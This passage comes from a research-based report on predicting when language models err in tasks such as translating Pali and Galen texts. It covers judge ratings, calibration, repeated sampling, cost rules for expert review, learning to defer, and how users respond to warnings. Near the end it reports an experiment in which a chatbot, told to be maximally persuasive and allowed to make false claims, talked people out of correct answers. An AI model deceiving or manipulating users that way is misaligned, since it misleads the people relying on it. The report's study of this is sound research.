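Metzger's own judgements confirmed that the ratings were useful, though less accurate than the panel's labels suggested. The stronger models' ratings separated the translations he thought had major errors from the rest with an AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.789 for the peers' ratings.

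Recall seemed to fall much further. The tenth that the stronger models rated riskiest contained 81.6 percent of the major errors according to the panel, but only 47.3 percent according to Metzger. Much of this difference arises because Metzger found 91 major errors in his 500 translations, so even a perfect ranking could have put only 50 of them, or 55 percent, in the riskiest tenth. The models' ratings put 43 there.

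### Why adding novelty made the ratings worse

Adding novelty, the best input-side predictor, to the stronger models' ratings, the best output-side check, made error detection worse. The AUC fell from 0.970 for the ratings alone to 0.968 when novelty had a tenth of the weight, 0.954 when it had three tenths and 0.926 when it had half.

A hypothetical pair of translations shows why. Both scores are in standard deviations above the average:

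| Translation | Risk from rating | Novelty | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty version of an ordinary passage | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Sound version of an unusual passage | 0.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The ratings rank the faulty translation as riskier, but the blend with novelty ranks the sound one as riskier because its passage is unusual. Novelty exposed too few errors that the judges had missed to justify such mistakes. Among the 300 riskiest translations by each score, novelty caught seven major errors that the ratings had missed, and among the 600 riskiest it caught only two.

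The ratings already reflected much of what novelty measures, since unusual passages tended to get lower ratings (the correlation between novelty and risk was 0.41). They also worked well on the most unusual passages, with an AUC of 0.960. The drop depends on the fixed weights. A method that learned to give novelty almost no weight would have avoided the drop, but it would have gained little.

A passage's novelty can be used to estimate how often translations of similarly novel passages fail, but not to identify which translations are wrong. In the judged sample, 3.1 percent of DeepSeek's translations had a major error, compared with 5.8 percent of Grok's and 11.6 percent of Qwen's. The sample wasn't perfectly balanced between the models, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference in quality, which a score computed from the Pali alone can't detect. A high score also doesn't justify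 rejecting a translation, since 93 percent of those in the most novel fifth had no major error.

The distinction matters less when every model fails on a passage, as happened with the two Galen passages richest in rare terms, because a warning about the passage then applies to each model's translation.

### How far the Pali results can be trusted

The three models whose ratings did best also decided which translations had errors. They saw Sujato's version only when deciding, but a misunderstanding they share could still affect both tasks. The AUC of 0.970 therefore partly measures how consistent these models are across the two tasks, and 0.924 is the better guide.

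Shared models don't explain the whole difference, because the peers' AUC fell even further, from 0.885 to 0.789, although none of them had been on the labelling panel. The choice of translations probably explains part of it. Metzger filled his set of 500 with borderline cases, including 80 on which the two rating panels disagreed, so 0.924 isn't an estimate for the whole collection either.

The human check also depends on one person. Metzger and the panel gave the same label to 72.4 percent of the 500 translations. Of the 117 that the panel considered major errors, he considered 85 major, 26 minor and 6 sound. Without a second Pali reader, no one can know how many of these disagreements are matters of opinion.

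The true rate of major errors could be above or below 2.9 percent. The panel was too severe on some translations, but Metzger found six major errors among the 383 translations in which the panel had found none. That rate is low, but translations without a major error outnumber those with one by about 33 to 1 in the whole collection, so even a few misses per hundred would add many errors.

Sujato's translation is also free online, so the judges may have learned parts of it in training. If so, their ratings would be less reliable for a text with no English version, such as Galen's drug book. Metzger didn't test this.

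The most important practical limit is the need for a stronger judge. Someone who cares about accuracy will probably use the best available model to translate, which leaves only models of similar strength to rate the translation. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) suggests that general strength may be the wrong measure of a judge anyway. The more expensive of two judges praised an answer with a mistake about intervals. It solved the same task in only one of three attempts and made variants of the same mistake. The cheaper judge succeeded all three times and was much harder to mislead.

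Testing each judge this way took twelve calls and cost between 3 and 15 pence. A historian could run a similar test before relying on a model's ratings of Galen, by asking the model to translate a few recipes whose ingredients scholars have already identified.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking the model for its confidence in its own answer is a check that takes much less computation. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models' average stated confidence was 88 percent, but only 79 percent of their answers were correct. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within a year, their average estimate was 34 percent, but the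 real chance was under 10 percent.

Some newer models do considerably better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Guessing at random and always stating 25 percent confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse.

Good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee it on another. In a chart-reading quiz reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 97.8 percent but answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, with a confidence of 89.3 percent and an accuracy of 97.1 percent.

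Stated confidence seems to be least useful for rare material. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, then checked whether each item was in a catalogue. At least 97 percent of the films were, but only 39 to 51 percent of the toys, most of which are obscure products. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 percent throughout. Removing low-confidence recommendations changed the share of missing items by at most 1.65 percentage points. Ravikumar suspects the models were rating how good a recommendation was, not whether the item existed, so a more precise question might help.

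A model's confidence may also add little to a count of how often the subject's name appears. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models typically rated their confidence as 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, confidence explained only about 2 percent of the variation in whether the model knew the fact. The rating would show a user that the subject was obscure, which was already clear from the question, but very little about whether the answer was right.

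### Repeated answers and second opinions

Repeated sampling relies on a model's guesses being less stable than its knowledge. A program groups the repeated answers by meaning, and semantic entropy measures how widely they are spread:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × log2 p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0 bits, and ten that split evenly between two meanings give 1 bit.

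The method fails when a model repeats the same mistake. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave the identical answer all ten times for about 12 percent of its hallucinations. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a bigger problem among very confident errors, those with an average token probability of at least 0.95. In models trained to follow instructions, 68.4 percent of these errors recurred when the model answered again.

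Huang and colleagues trace the problem to that training. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.78 for base models but 0.51 for the trained versions, hardly better than guessing. Confident errors were most common for subjects of low to middling popularity, with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia views a month. But the models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and other tests have given better results.

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, compared three kinds of check on PopQA, the questions about popular and obscure subjects. The figures are AUCs for the best method of each kind:

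| Check | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Rating by a model | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Chauhan picked the best methods using the same questions they were scored on, so these figures slightly overstate how well the methods work. Repeated sampling worked fairly well for rare subjects. Depending on the model, answers varied on 50 to 59 percent of questions about rare subjects and 7 to 31 percent of those about popular ones, though there were only 45 popular subjects.

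But for 13 to 31 percent of the rare subjects, the model confidently gave the same answer every time. Some of those answers were correct, but Chauhan suggests that others were just the most common answer to that type of question, such as "politician" for an occupation. Repeated sampling can therefore miss errors caused by the model's tendency to give common answers. All three kinds of check performed close to chance on questions that have no answer.

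A second model may detect an error that the first model keeps repeating. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, ran the first model's answer through a second model and measured how improbable the words were under the second model. On multiple-choice questions, this gave an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't have to be larger, as long as it came from a different family. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters.

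Different models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models with no publicly known connection chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Accurate models tended to share more of their errors than inaccurate ones. If three translators all replace an obscure mineral with the same familiar one, a score based on their disagreement will be low even though all three are wrong.

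### When an input-side warning is still useful

A count of rare words adds most when the available output-side check is weak. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, counted how often the phrases in a question appeared in a model's own training data. The counts alone had an AUC of about 0.6, lower than that of the probability the model gave to its answer. Adding them to that probability, along with counts for the answer and the probability of the question, raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 59 to 73 percent on one set of questions, but by only one or two points on two others. The gain can't be attributed to the input-side counts alone, because the other features were added with them. Still, the contrast with the Pali study makes sense, because novelty could add almost nothing to the ratings there.

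An input-side score is available before anyone pays for a translation, and it doesn't depend on any model's knowledge of the subject. If every available judge lacks information about a copper compound, they may all approve the wrong name for it, but the source term will still be rare in the reference corpus, so the score can still flag it.

Metzger proposes selecting passages by novelty and then having stronger models rate only those. Rating all 46,479 translations three times would take 139,437 calls, compared with 27,888 for the most novel fifth. But even perfect ratings would find at most 48.7 percent of the major errors, because the rest are in translations that wouldn't be rated. Metzger didn't test the whole sequence, and whether the saving is worth the missed errors depends on how much harm each one would do.

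A low rarity score is also weak evidence that an answer is right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separated hallucinations with no basis in what a model had learned about a subject from those that resembled recalled facts. The first kind made up 94 percent of answers about the least popular subjects, so a warning about those subjects would be justified. The second kind made up 1 percent of answers about the least popular subjects but 14 percent of answers about the most popular, which would be rated safe if judged by popularity. In the Pali study, even the fifth of translations with the lowest preliminary risk had a major error rate of 1.8 percent. A project that relies on such scores should therefore have an expert check a random sample of the low-risk translations too.

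## From a risk score to a decision: accept, look it up or ask an expert

An editor deciding whether to pay for a review of a translated Pali passage needs to know how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and what the review costs. A source novelty index of 0.9 is not enough on its own to make that decision.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A project can find out what its scores mean from a sample of outputs that experts have judged:

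1. Choose outputs with high, middling and low scores, and have experts mark each one as a success or a failure.
2. Group the outputs by score and calculate the failure rate in each group. If the sample contains extra high-risk outputs, as Metzger's did, weight each output by the number it represents.
3. Use these rates to predict the number of failures in a second set of judged outputs, and compare the prediction with the actual number.

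The second set must not overlap with the first. When Metzger tested combinations of scores, he kept all three translations of a passage in the same set. Otherwise, a method could do well on a passage because it had already seen another translation of it.

A project can also fit a curve instead of using groups. A common choice is the logistic curve:

probability of failure = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

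A program chooses a and b to fit the judged sample. If a is −3.7 and b is 0.7, for example, scores of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to risks of 2.4, 4.7 and 9.1 percent. A curve makes better use of a small sample, because every judged output helps set a and b. But it gives exact-looking figures even where there is no evidence. A curve fitted to the Galen results would assign a risk to passages with rare-term ratios between 0.24 and 0.40, although the study included no such passages.

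When failures are rare, the precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many failures the sample contains. These ranges are for a random sample with a failure rate of 2.9 percent, the estimated rate of major errors in the Pali study:

| Failures found | Outputs judged | 95 percent range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 170 | 1.0% to 6.8% |
| 10 | about 340 | 1.4% to 5.4% |
| 30 | about 1,020 | 2.0% to 4.2% |
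| 100 | about 3,400 | 2.4% to 3.6% |

A reasonable minimum for estimating a failure rate is about 30 failures, or about 30 in each group to compare high-risk and low-risk outputs. In the Pali study's most novel fifth, where 7.1 percent of translations have a major error, experts would have to judge about 420 translations to find 30 failures. In the rest, where the rate is 1.9 percent, they would have to judge about 1,600. Even if they find no failures in 100 translations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

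Metzger's sample contained 207 major errors. That was enough to compare scores, but he considered it too few to justify choosing a trained detector over a simple weighted sum. When he split the errors by the model that produced the translation, only 31 came from DeepSeek.

### The cost rule

Suppose an output has a probability p of being wrong, an error costs E, and a review costs R. Accepting the output costs p × E on average. If the expert always finds and corrects an error, reviewing it costs R. A review is therefore worthwhile if:

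p × E > R, or equivalently p > R ÷ E

If an error does as much harm as 20 reviews cost, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent.

*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits this approach to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern recognition. Chow's rule is for a program that must either assign an item to a category or decline to answer. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the program should answer only if its answer is more than 80 percent likely to be correct. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes a more general version that also assigns a penalty to correct answers, though this is usually zero.

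According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody knows the exact probabilities in practice. But the decision depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* notes. With a threshold of 5 percent, estimating a risk at 20 percent when it is really 40 percent doesn't change the decision, but estimating 4 percent when it is really 8 percent leads to the wrong one. An estimate is therefore good enough once its whole plausible range is on one side of the threshold. In the table above, 10 failures are too few, because the range still includes 5 percent, but 30 are enough.

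Real experts miss some errors and occasionally "correct" something that was right. If an expert corrects a share d of the errors and spoils a share s of the sound outputs, a review is worthwhile if:

p × d × E − (1 − p) × s × E > R

### What the rule recommends for the Pali translations

The most novel fifth of the Pali collection contains 9,296 translations and an estimated 664 major errors, or one in 14. The other 37,183 contain about 699, or one in 53. These figures give the smallest error cost, measured in reviews, at which checking each group pays:

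| Expert | Most novel fifth | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects every error | 14 | 53 |
| Corrects 80 percent of errors | 18 | 66 |
| Corrects 80 percent and spoils 1 percent of sound translations | 21 | 191 |

With a perfect expert, the novelty score changes the decision only if a major error costs between 14 and 53 times as much as a review. Below that range, neither group is worth reviewing, and above it, both are. The last row shows that an expert who spoils 1 percent of the sound translations undoes most of the benefit of reviewing the low-risk group, where fewer than 2 percent of translations have a major error.

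These are the total costs with a perfect expert, in units of one review:

| Cost of a major error | Review nothing | Review the most novel fifth | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 13,630 | 16,286 | 46,479 |
| 30 reviews | 40,890 | 30,266 | 46,479 |
| 100 reviews | 136,300 | 79,196 | 46,479 |

If a major error is 30 times as bad as doing a review, a project without a risk score should review nothing, because the average translation has a 2.9 percent chance of a major error and review becomes worthwhile only above 3.3 percent. With the score, the project can reduce its combined loss from errors and reviewing by about a quarter.

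The range from 14 to 53 comes from dividing the collection into only two groups. Within the most novel fifth, some translations are probably much riskier than others, and those would be worth reviewing even if errors were less serious. Of the 500 translations that ranked highest on Metzger's preliminary score, which also used the translations themselves, 28 percent had a major error. Reviewing those is worthwhile if an error is at least about four times as bad as having to do a review.

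The calculation also ignores minor errors, which a reviewer would correct at the same time. About 17 percent of translations in the most novel fifth have one, compared with 7 percent of the rest. If each minor error counts as much as two reviews, the range for major errors shifts to between about 9 and 45.

Many projects can't quantify the harm an error would do. A wrong mineral might do little harm in a historian's private notes and a great deal in a published edition. Such a project can instead decide how many outputs to review, which requires only a ranking. That decision still implies a judgment about how bad an error is relative to the work of reviewing. An editor who reviews only the most novel fifth is acting as if a major error were as bad as the work of between 14 and 53 reviews, and can ask whether that is plausible.

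### How many answers a user can accept

An accuracy-rejection curve plots the accuracy of the remaining cases as the riskiest are removed first, so it shows the result of every possible threshold. In the hypothetical set of 100 passages with 16 failures, accuracy is 84 percent for all the passages, 95 percent without the 20 riskiest and 98 percent without the 50 riskiest. A reader who tolerates an error rate of 5 percent can accept 80 passages, while one who tolerates 2 percent can accept 50. For the Pali translations, removing the most novel fifth raises the share without a major error from 97.1 to 98.1 percent.

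*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a benchmark that scores a model and its assessor as a pair. Its main measure is the share of cases a user can accept while keeping the error rate among them below 5, 10 or 20 percent. A model that always fails is perfectly predictable, but it gets no credit because a user can't accept any of its answers.

The team paired 41 language models, including three versions of GPT-4o, with 12 simple assessors each. The assessors' only input was the text of a question, converted into numbers. The team trained them on each model's results on one part of MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and used them to predict its results on another part.

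Most assessors ranked questions about as well as chance, and the best had AUCs of about 0.7. The best pairs could accept a good share of the questions at an error tolerance of 20 percent. That share fell sharply at 10 percent and was close to zero below 5 percent. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of questions unlike those in training, the shares were smaller, and different pairs did best.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the drop. The most accurate model answered 75 percent of the questions correctly, so it failed on 250 out of every 1,000. Even an assessor that never withheld a correct answer would have to catch:

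- 25 percent of the failures to meet a tolerance of 20 percent
- 67 percent to meet a tolerance of 10 percent
- 84 percent to meet a tolerance of 5 percent

These were basic assessors for models from 2024 or earlier, and the ADeLe ratings have since predicted failure better. More accurate models also have fewer failures to catch. The results still show why a predictor that seems useful for moderate risks may be nearly useless where errors are very harmful.

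Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the assessor's worst mistakes for one version of GPT-4o. The model failed on some short, apparently easy questions that the assessor had rated as safe, and correctly answered some long ones, many about law or engineering, that the assessor had rated as risky. The team looked at only ten questions, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence that length is a poor guide to difficulty.

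### Learning when to defer

The cost rule assumes that an expert is equally reliable on every case. In learning to defer, a system is trained to take account of the cases where the expert does well or badly. In its basic form, which Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe, the system defers if:

P(expert is right | input) ≥ P(model is right | input)

A high risk of model failure doesn't by itself justify asking an expert. If scholars dispute what a word means, as with Galen's *chalkitis*, an expert may not be able to improve on the model's guess. But an expert could easily correct a mistranslation of *elelisphakos* (sage), even if that word were just as rare.

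For a task such as reading X-rays, the system scores each possible diagnosis and the option of deferring to an expert. Each training example raises the score of the correct diagnosis, and it raises the deferral score only if the expert got that example right. For a new X-ray, the system defers if the deferral score is highest, and otherwise gives the diagnosis with the highest score.

A user can't retrain a commercial language model in this way. But *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method that leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate router to choose between it and one or more experts. The router can also factor in each expert's fee.

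The standard way to train a router requires every expert's answer to every example, which is difficult if experts are few. DeSalvo and colleagues ask at most one expert about each example, and they ask more often when the routing rules that still fit the evidence give conflicting results for that expert. Their method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40 percent of the expert queries. However, it assumes that the correct answers are already known, which isn't true of an untranslated book.

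Busy experts change the rule itself, because each new case delays those behind it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add the expected cost of this delay to the cost of the review:

defer if p × E > R + expected cost of the added delay

If an error is as bad as 30 expert reviews and there is no delay, a case should go to the expert when its risk is above 3.3 percent. If a backlog triples the total burden of a review, the threshold rises to 10 percent. The most novel fifth of the Pali translations, with an average risk of 7.1 percent, would then no longer qualify for review as a group.

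Another problem is that a system that learns while it works gets feedback on an answer only when it defers to an expert. If the first few answers of a certain kind happen to be correct, the system may treat all such answers as safe and stop sending them to experts, so the mistake is never corrected. Saketos and colleagues prevent this by using the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the evidence, so that cases keep going to experts until there is enough evidence. They tested the method on mathematical and medical questions and found that accounting for the queue was essential when experts were slow. They assume that experts are always right.

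An expert's reliability can also change within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. If those figures were overall accuracy, a model that was right 78 percent of the time should defer to the radiologists in the early morning but not in the late morning.

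Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right and defers less when the expert is doing badly. It consistently beat standard learning to defer on images, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts in these tests were simulated, some to follow the changing accuracy of real people. The method needs someone to check the expert's decisions soon after they are made, which would be hard for translations of Galen.

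### Looking something up

A search is a middle option between accepting an answer and asking an expert. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, show that it is worthwhile if it is expected to reduce the cost of errors by more than its own fee. Suppose a translation has a 7.1 percent risk of a major error, and a dictionary search costs a fifth of a review and lowers the risk to 4 percent. The expected costs, in reviews, are:

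| Cost of an error | Accept | Look it up | Ask a perfect expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reviews | 0.36 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 15 reviews | 1.07 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 30 reviews | 2.14 | 1.40 | 1 |

The search is the cheapest option if an error costs between about 6 and 20 reviews.

A source may also help one expert more than another, so the system should choose the expert and the source together. Montreuil and colleagues give an example in which one expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without a source and 0.90 with it, while another has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the source. But one natural training method picks the second expert, because it counts the first expert's 0.90 even though nobody would choose that option.

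Min and colleagues' QuCo-RAG uses counts from a training corpus to decide when a model should search. It has two triggers:

- Before the model answers, search if the average number of mentions of the entities in the question is below 1,000.
- After each sentence, search if min cooc(A, B) < 1. Here cooc(A, B) is the number of 1,000-token stretches of the corpus that contain both entities in a claim, and min selects the claim with the lowest count.

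The first trigger predicts failure from the input, and the second checks the output. The second uses the minimum because a single unsupported claim can make an answer wrong.

One test question asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title is rare, so the first trigger started a search, and the model correctly named the director, Xawery Żuławski. It then gave a made-up name for his mother, Anna Żuławski. That name and the director's never appear together in the corpus, so the second trigger started another search, which found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

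Min and colleagues tested the system on OLMo 2 models with 1,000 questions from each of two collections, 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA. Most of the questions require combining several facts. The scores are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the expected one:

| Model and questions | No search | Best other method | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 20.1 | 25.3 | 32.7 |
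| 7B, HotpotQA | 22.6 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| 13B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.5 | 29.7 | 41.7 |
| 13B, HotpotQA | 24.4 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| 32B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.3 | 37.4 | 46.8 |
| 32B, HotpotQA | 22.0 | 30.8 | 41.6 |

The gains over the best other method range from 5.3 to 12.0 points. The second trigger contributed more, but the first, rarity, was useful by itself. With only the first trigger, the smallest model searched for about three quarters of the questions and scored 27.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 23.7 when it searched once for every question.

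Min and colleagues raised the threshold from 1,000 mentions to as high as 10 million with almost no effect on accuracy. About 75 percent of the questions were already below 1,000, so a higher threshold could add searches only for the remaining quarter. A threshold of 1,000 may not suit questions about more familiar subjects.

In these results, the riskiest questions weren't always the ones where a search helped most. Without searching, the smallest model answered about 12 percent of questions correctly when their entities averaged 50 mentions or fewer, and about 25 percent when they averaged more. Accuracy varied little above 50 mentions. Yet QuCo-RAG raised accuracy by about 17 points for entities with more than 1,000 mentions, as much as for those with 1 to 10. The second trigger probably explains much of the gain for common entities, since the first would not have fired. The threshold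 for searching should therefore depend on both the risk and how much a search would reduce it.

In a sample of wrong answers, the second trigger caught only 52 percent of the false sentences on HotpotQA and 47 percent on 2WikiMultihopQA. Most of the sentences it missed gave a wrong relation between two entities that do appear together, such as naming a film's producer as its director. Also checking whether the corpus contains the claim as a phrase raised detection to about 80 percent and accuracy by about 2 points, but required 39 to 51 percent more searches. The system sometimes searches needlessly, for example when a text has "NYC" and the corpus has "New York City". Min and colleagues accept this because an extra search does far less harm than an undetected error, the same reasoning as in the cost rule.

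The team then used the OLMo 2 corpus as a stand-in for the unpublished training data of other models. QuCo-RAG beat the best other method by 3.0 to 14.1 points for Qwen2.5, 2.7 to 4.9 for Llama 3, 4.6 to 8.1 for GPT-4.1 and 5.5 to 8.7 for GPT-5-chat. Min and colleagues attribute this to the large overlap between web-scale training collections. The results are encouraging for anyone who has to use a substitute corpus, but they measure the whole system, including the benefit of the searches, so they don't show how accurately the counts predict which questions a closed model will get wrong.

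On biomedical questions, the smallest OLMo 2 model's accuracy rose from 55.2 to 66.4 percent when the system counted in the same corpus and searched medical texts. A similar system for Galen could look up rare ingredients in a dictionary of ancient Greek, but it would help much less with disputed ones.

### New fields and newer models

A threshold depends on the texts, the model, the experts and the use of the output. A change in one of them doesn't always mean starting again:

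| What has changed | Corpus and word counts | Judged sample | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language or field | Replace | Replace | Replace |
| Model | Usually keep | Replace | Keep |
| Use of the output | Keep | Keep | New cost of an error |
| Experts' workload or reliability | Keep | Keep | New cost or benefit of a review |

According to Metzger, the parts of his method that are specific to Pali are the program that splits the text into words, the rarity counts and the criteria for an error. A project on Sanskrit would have to replace all three, set a new threshold for calling a word rare and collect new judgements to learn how often each score goes with an error. Texts that already have a human translation are the easiest to judge, but if the model saw that translation in training, its error rate on them will probably be too low to use as an estimate for untranslated texts.

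A new model mainly changes the error rates. If it makes half as many major errors as the old models at every level of novelty, the most novel fifth is worth checking only when a major error costs at least as much as 28 reviews, up from 14. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the project should stop reviewing. With the old threshold, it would keep paying for 9,296 reviews to prevent about 332 errors, which together cost only as much as 6,640 reviews.

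A new model is unlikely to improve evenly across all passages. If it has mainly learned rare vocabulary, novelty may no longer distinguish risky passages from safe ones, and a new threshold won't help. Two current models can also need different thresholds. Qwen's translations in the Pali sample had major errors almost four times as often as DeepSeek's, so a threshold set for Qwen would send far too many of DeepSeek's translations to experts.

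Risk also becomes harder to measure as models improve. If the rate of major errors fell from 2.9 to about 1.5 percent, experts would have to judge about 2,000 random translations, instead of about 1,000, to find 30 errors. Sampling high-risk translations more often, and weighting the results to correct for this, can reduce the work. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that an assessor trained on the results of many models needs fewer test results from each new model.

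Random checks of accepted outputs can also reveal an outdated threshold. If the expected rate of major errors is 1.9 percent, a sample of 500 should contain nine or ten. Finding 20 would be strong evidence that the old estimate no longer holds.

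## What people do when told that an answer may be unreliable

A threshold for expert review prevents errors only if readers follow it. A historian who sees a warning on a page of drug recipes may ignore it, set the page aside, or stop trusting the whole translation, including the accurate parts. Most experiments on how people react to such warnings use short questions rather than translations, but they give some idea of which response is likely.

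### What people infer from a few answers

Without a warning, people use the answers they have already seen to guess where a model will succeed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The team collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

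For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's estimate for the other. A small language model trained on these judgements could predict from the questions which pairs would change someone's mind, with an AUC of 0.81. It predicted a change of mind more often after a wrong answer (46 percent) than after a right one (32 percent).

People can easily be wrong when they use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. People who saw a correct answer to a puzzle about soccer players swapping positions became more confident that a nearly identical puzzle would be answered correctly, but Llama 2 got it wrong.

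Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to show how a more capable model can do worse in practice. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user may correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second is good for all mathematics. This user will get a larger share of wrong answers from the second model, even though it can answer more questions.

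The team then scored eight real models by how well people's expectations matched the models' results. GPT-4 had the best score when wrongly trusting an answer and wrongly distrusting one counted equally. It had the worst score when errors counted so heavily that a user should rely on a model only if at least 99 percent sure. The gap at that level was small, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and Alpaca, a far weaker model, scoring highest at 0.392. The scores also rely on the small model's predictions of what people would believe, because nobody in the study chose which questions to give GPT-4.

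*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), a later experiment with 577 people, found that people used the AI less when it made more errors, but that errors on easy tasks reduced use no more than errors on hard ones. People seem to notice the number of errors more than the kind, which makes it harder for them to learn where a model fails.

### Trust and feedback

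Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two options, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how many people it won over in that last conversation:

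| Experiment | Told the right answers? | Chatbot always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (140 online participants) | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant had been unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot always argued for a wrong answer. The third experiment also randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so a difference between the groups of students can't explain the result.

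People's trust depended on the chatbot's record only when they learned the right answers. When they didn't, a chatbot that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had always been right (the difference between 38 and 48 percent could be due to chance). Trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

The fourth experiment added human advisers. A good record made GPT-5 much more persuasive but made little difference for the human advisers, who persuaded 51 percent with a perfect record and 45 percent with a mixed one.

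The students in the second experiment rated the chatbot that was always right as making fewer errors than the one that was always wrong (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally often. They did so even though they had all read beforehand that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. Because every group read this notice, the study can't show whether it helped.

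Even with feedback, people trusted or distrusted the chatbot as a whole. In the third experiment, a chatbot that had been right four times persuaded two thirds of people to abandon a correct answer, although their average confidence in that answer had been 95 percent. Their trust matched the chatbot's record but not its reliability on that question, which calibrated trust has to match.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary chatbot, because Jones and colleagues told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false claims. A translation comes without arguments for accepting it, so the closest comparison is the part of the third experiment in which the chatbot gave only a one-line answer. With feedback, the chatbot persuaded 25 percent of people if it had always been right and 6 percent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures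 were 19 and 16 percent. People followed the one-line answers much less often, but they still needed feedback to tell a reliable chatbot from an unreliable one.

People in specialist fields often get no such feedback. A historian using a machine translation of the drug book, for example, may never learn which recipes were mistranslated. If the results extend to translation, using a model for years wouldn't teach the historian where it fails. Someone else would have to provide that information, perhaps by having experts check a sample of translations and telling readers what they found.

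### Confidence labels and sources

Two common ways to help readers judge an answer are to show the model's confidence and to list sources. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested both on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure.

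One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one of five indicators:

- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85 or 30
- icons of sources
- icons of sources with a sentence suggesting high or low confidence

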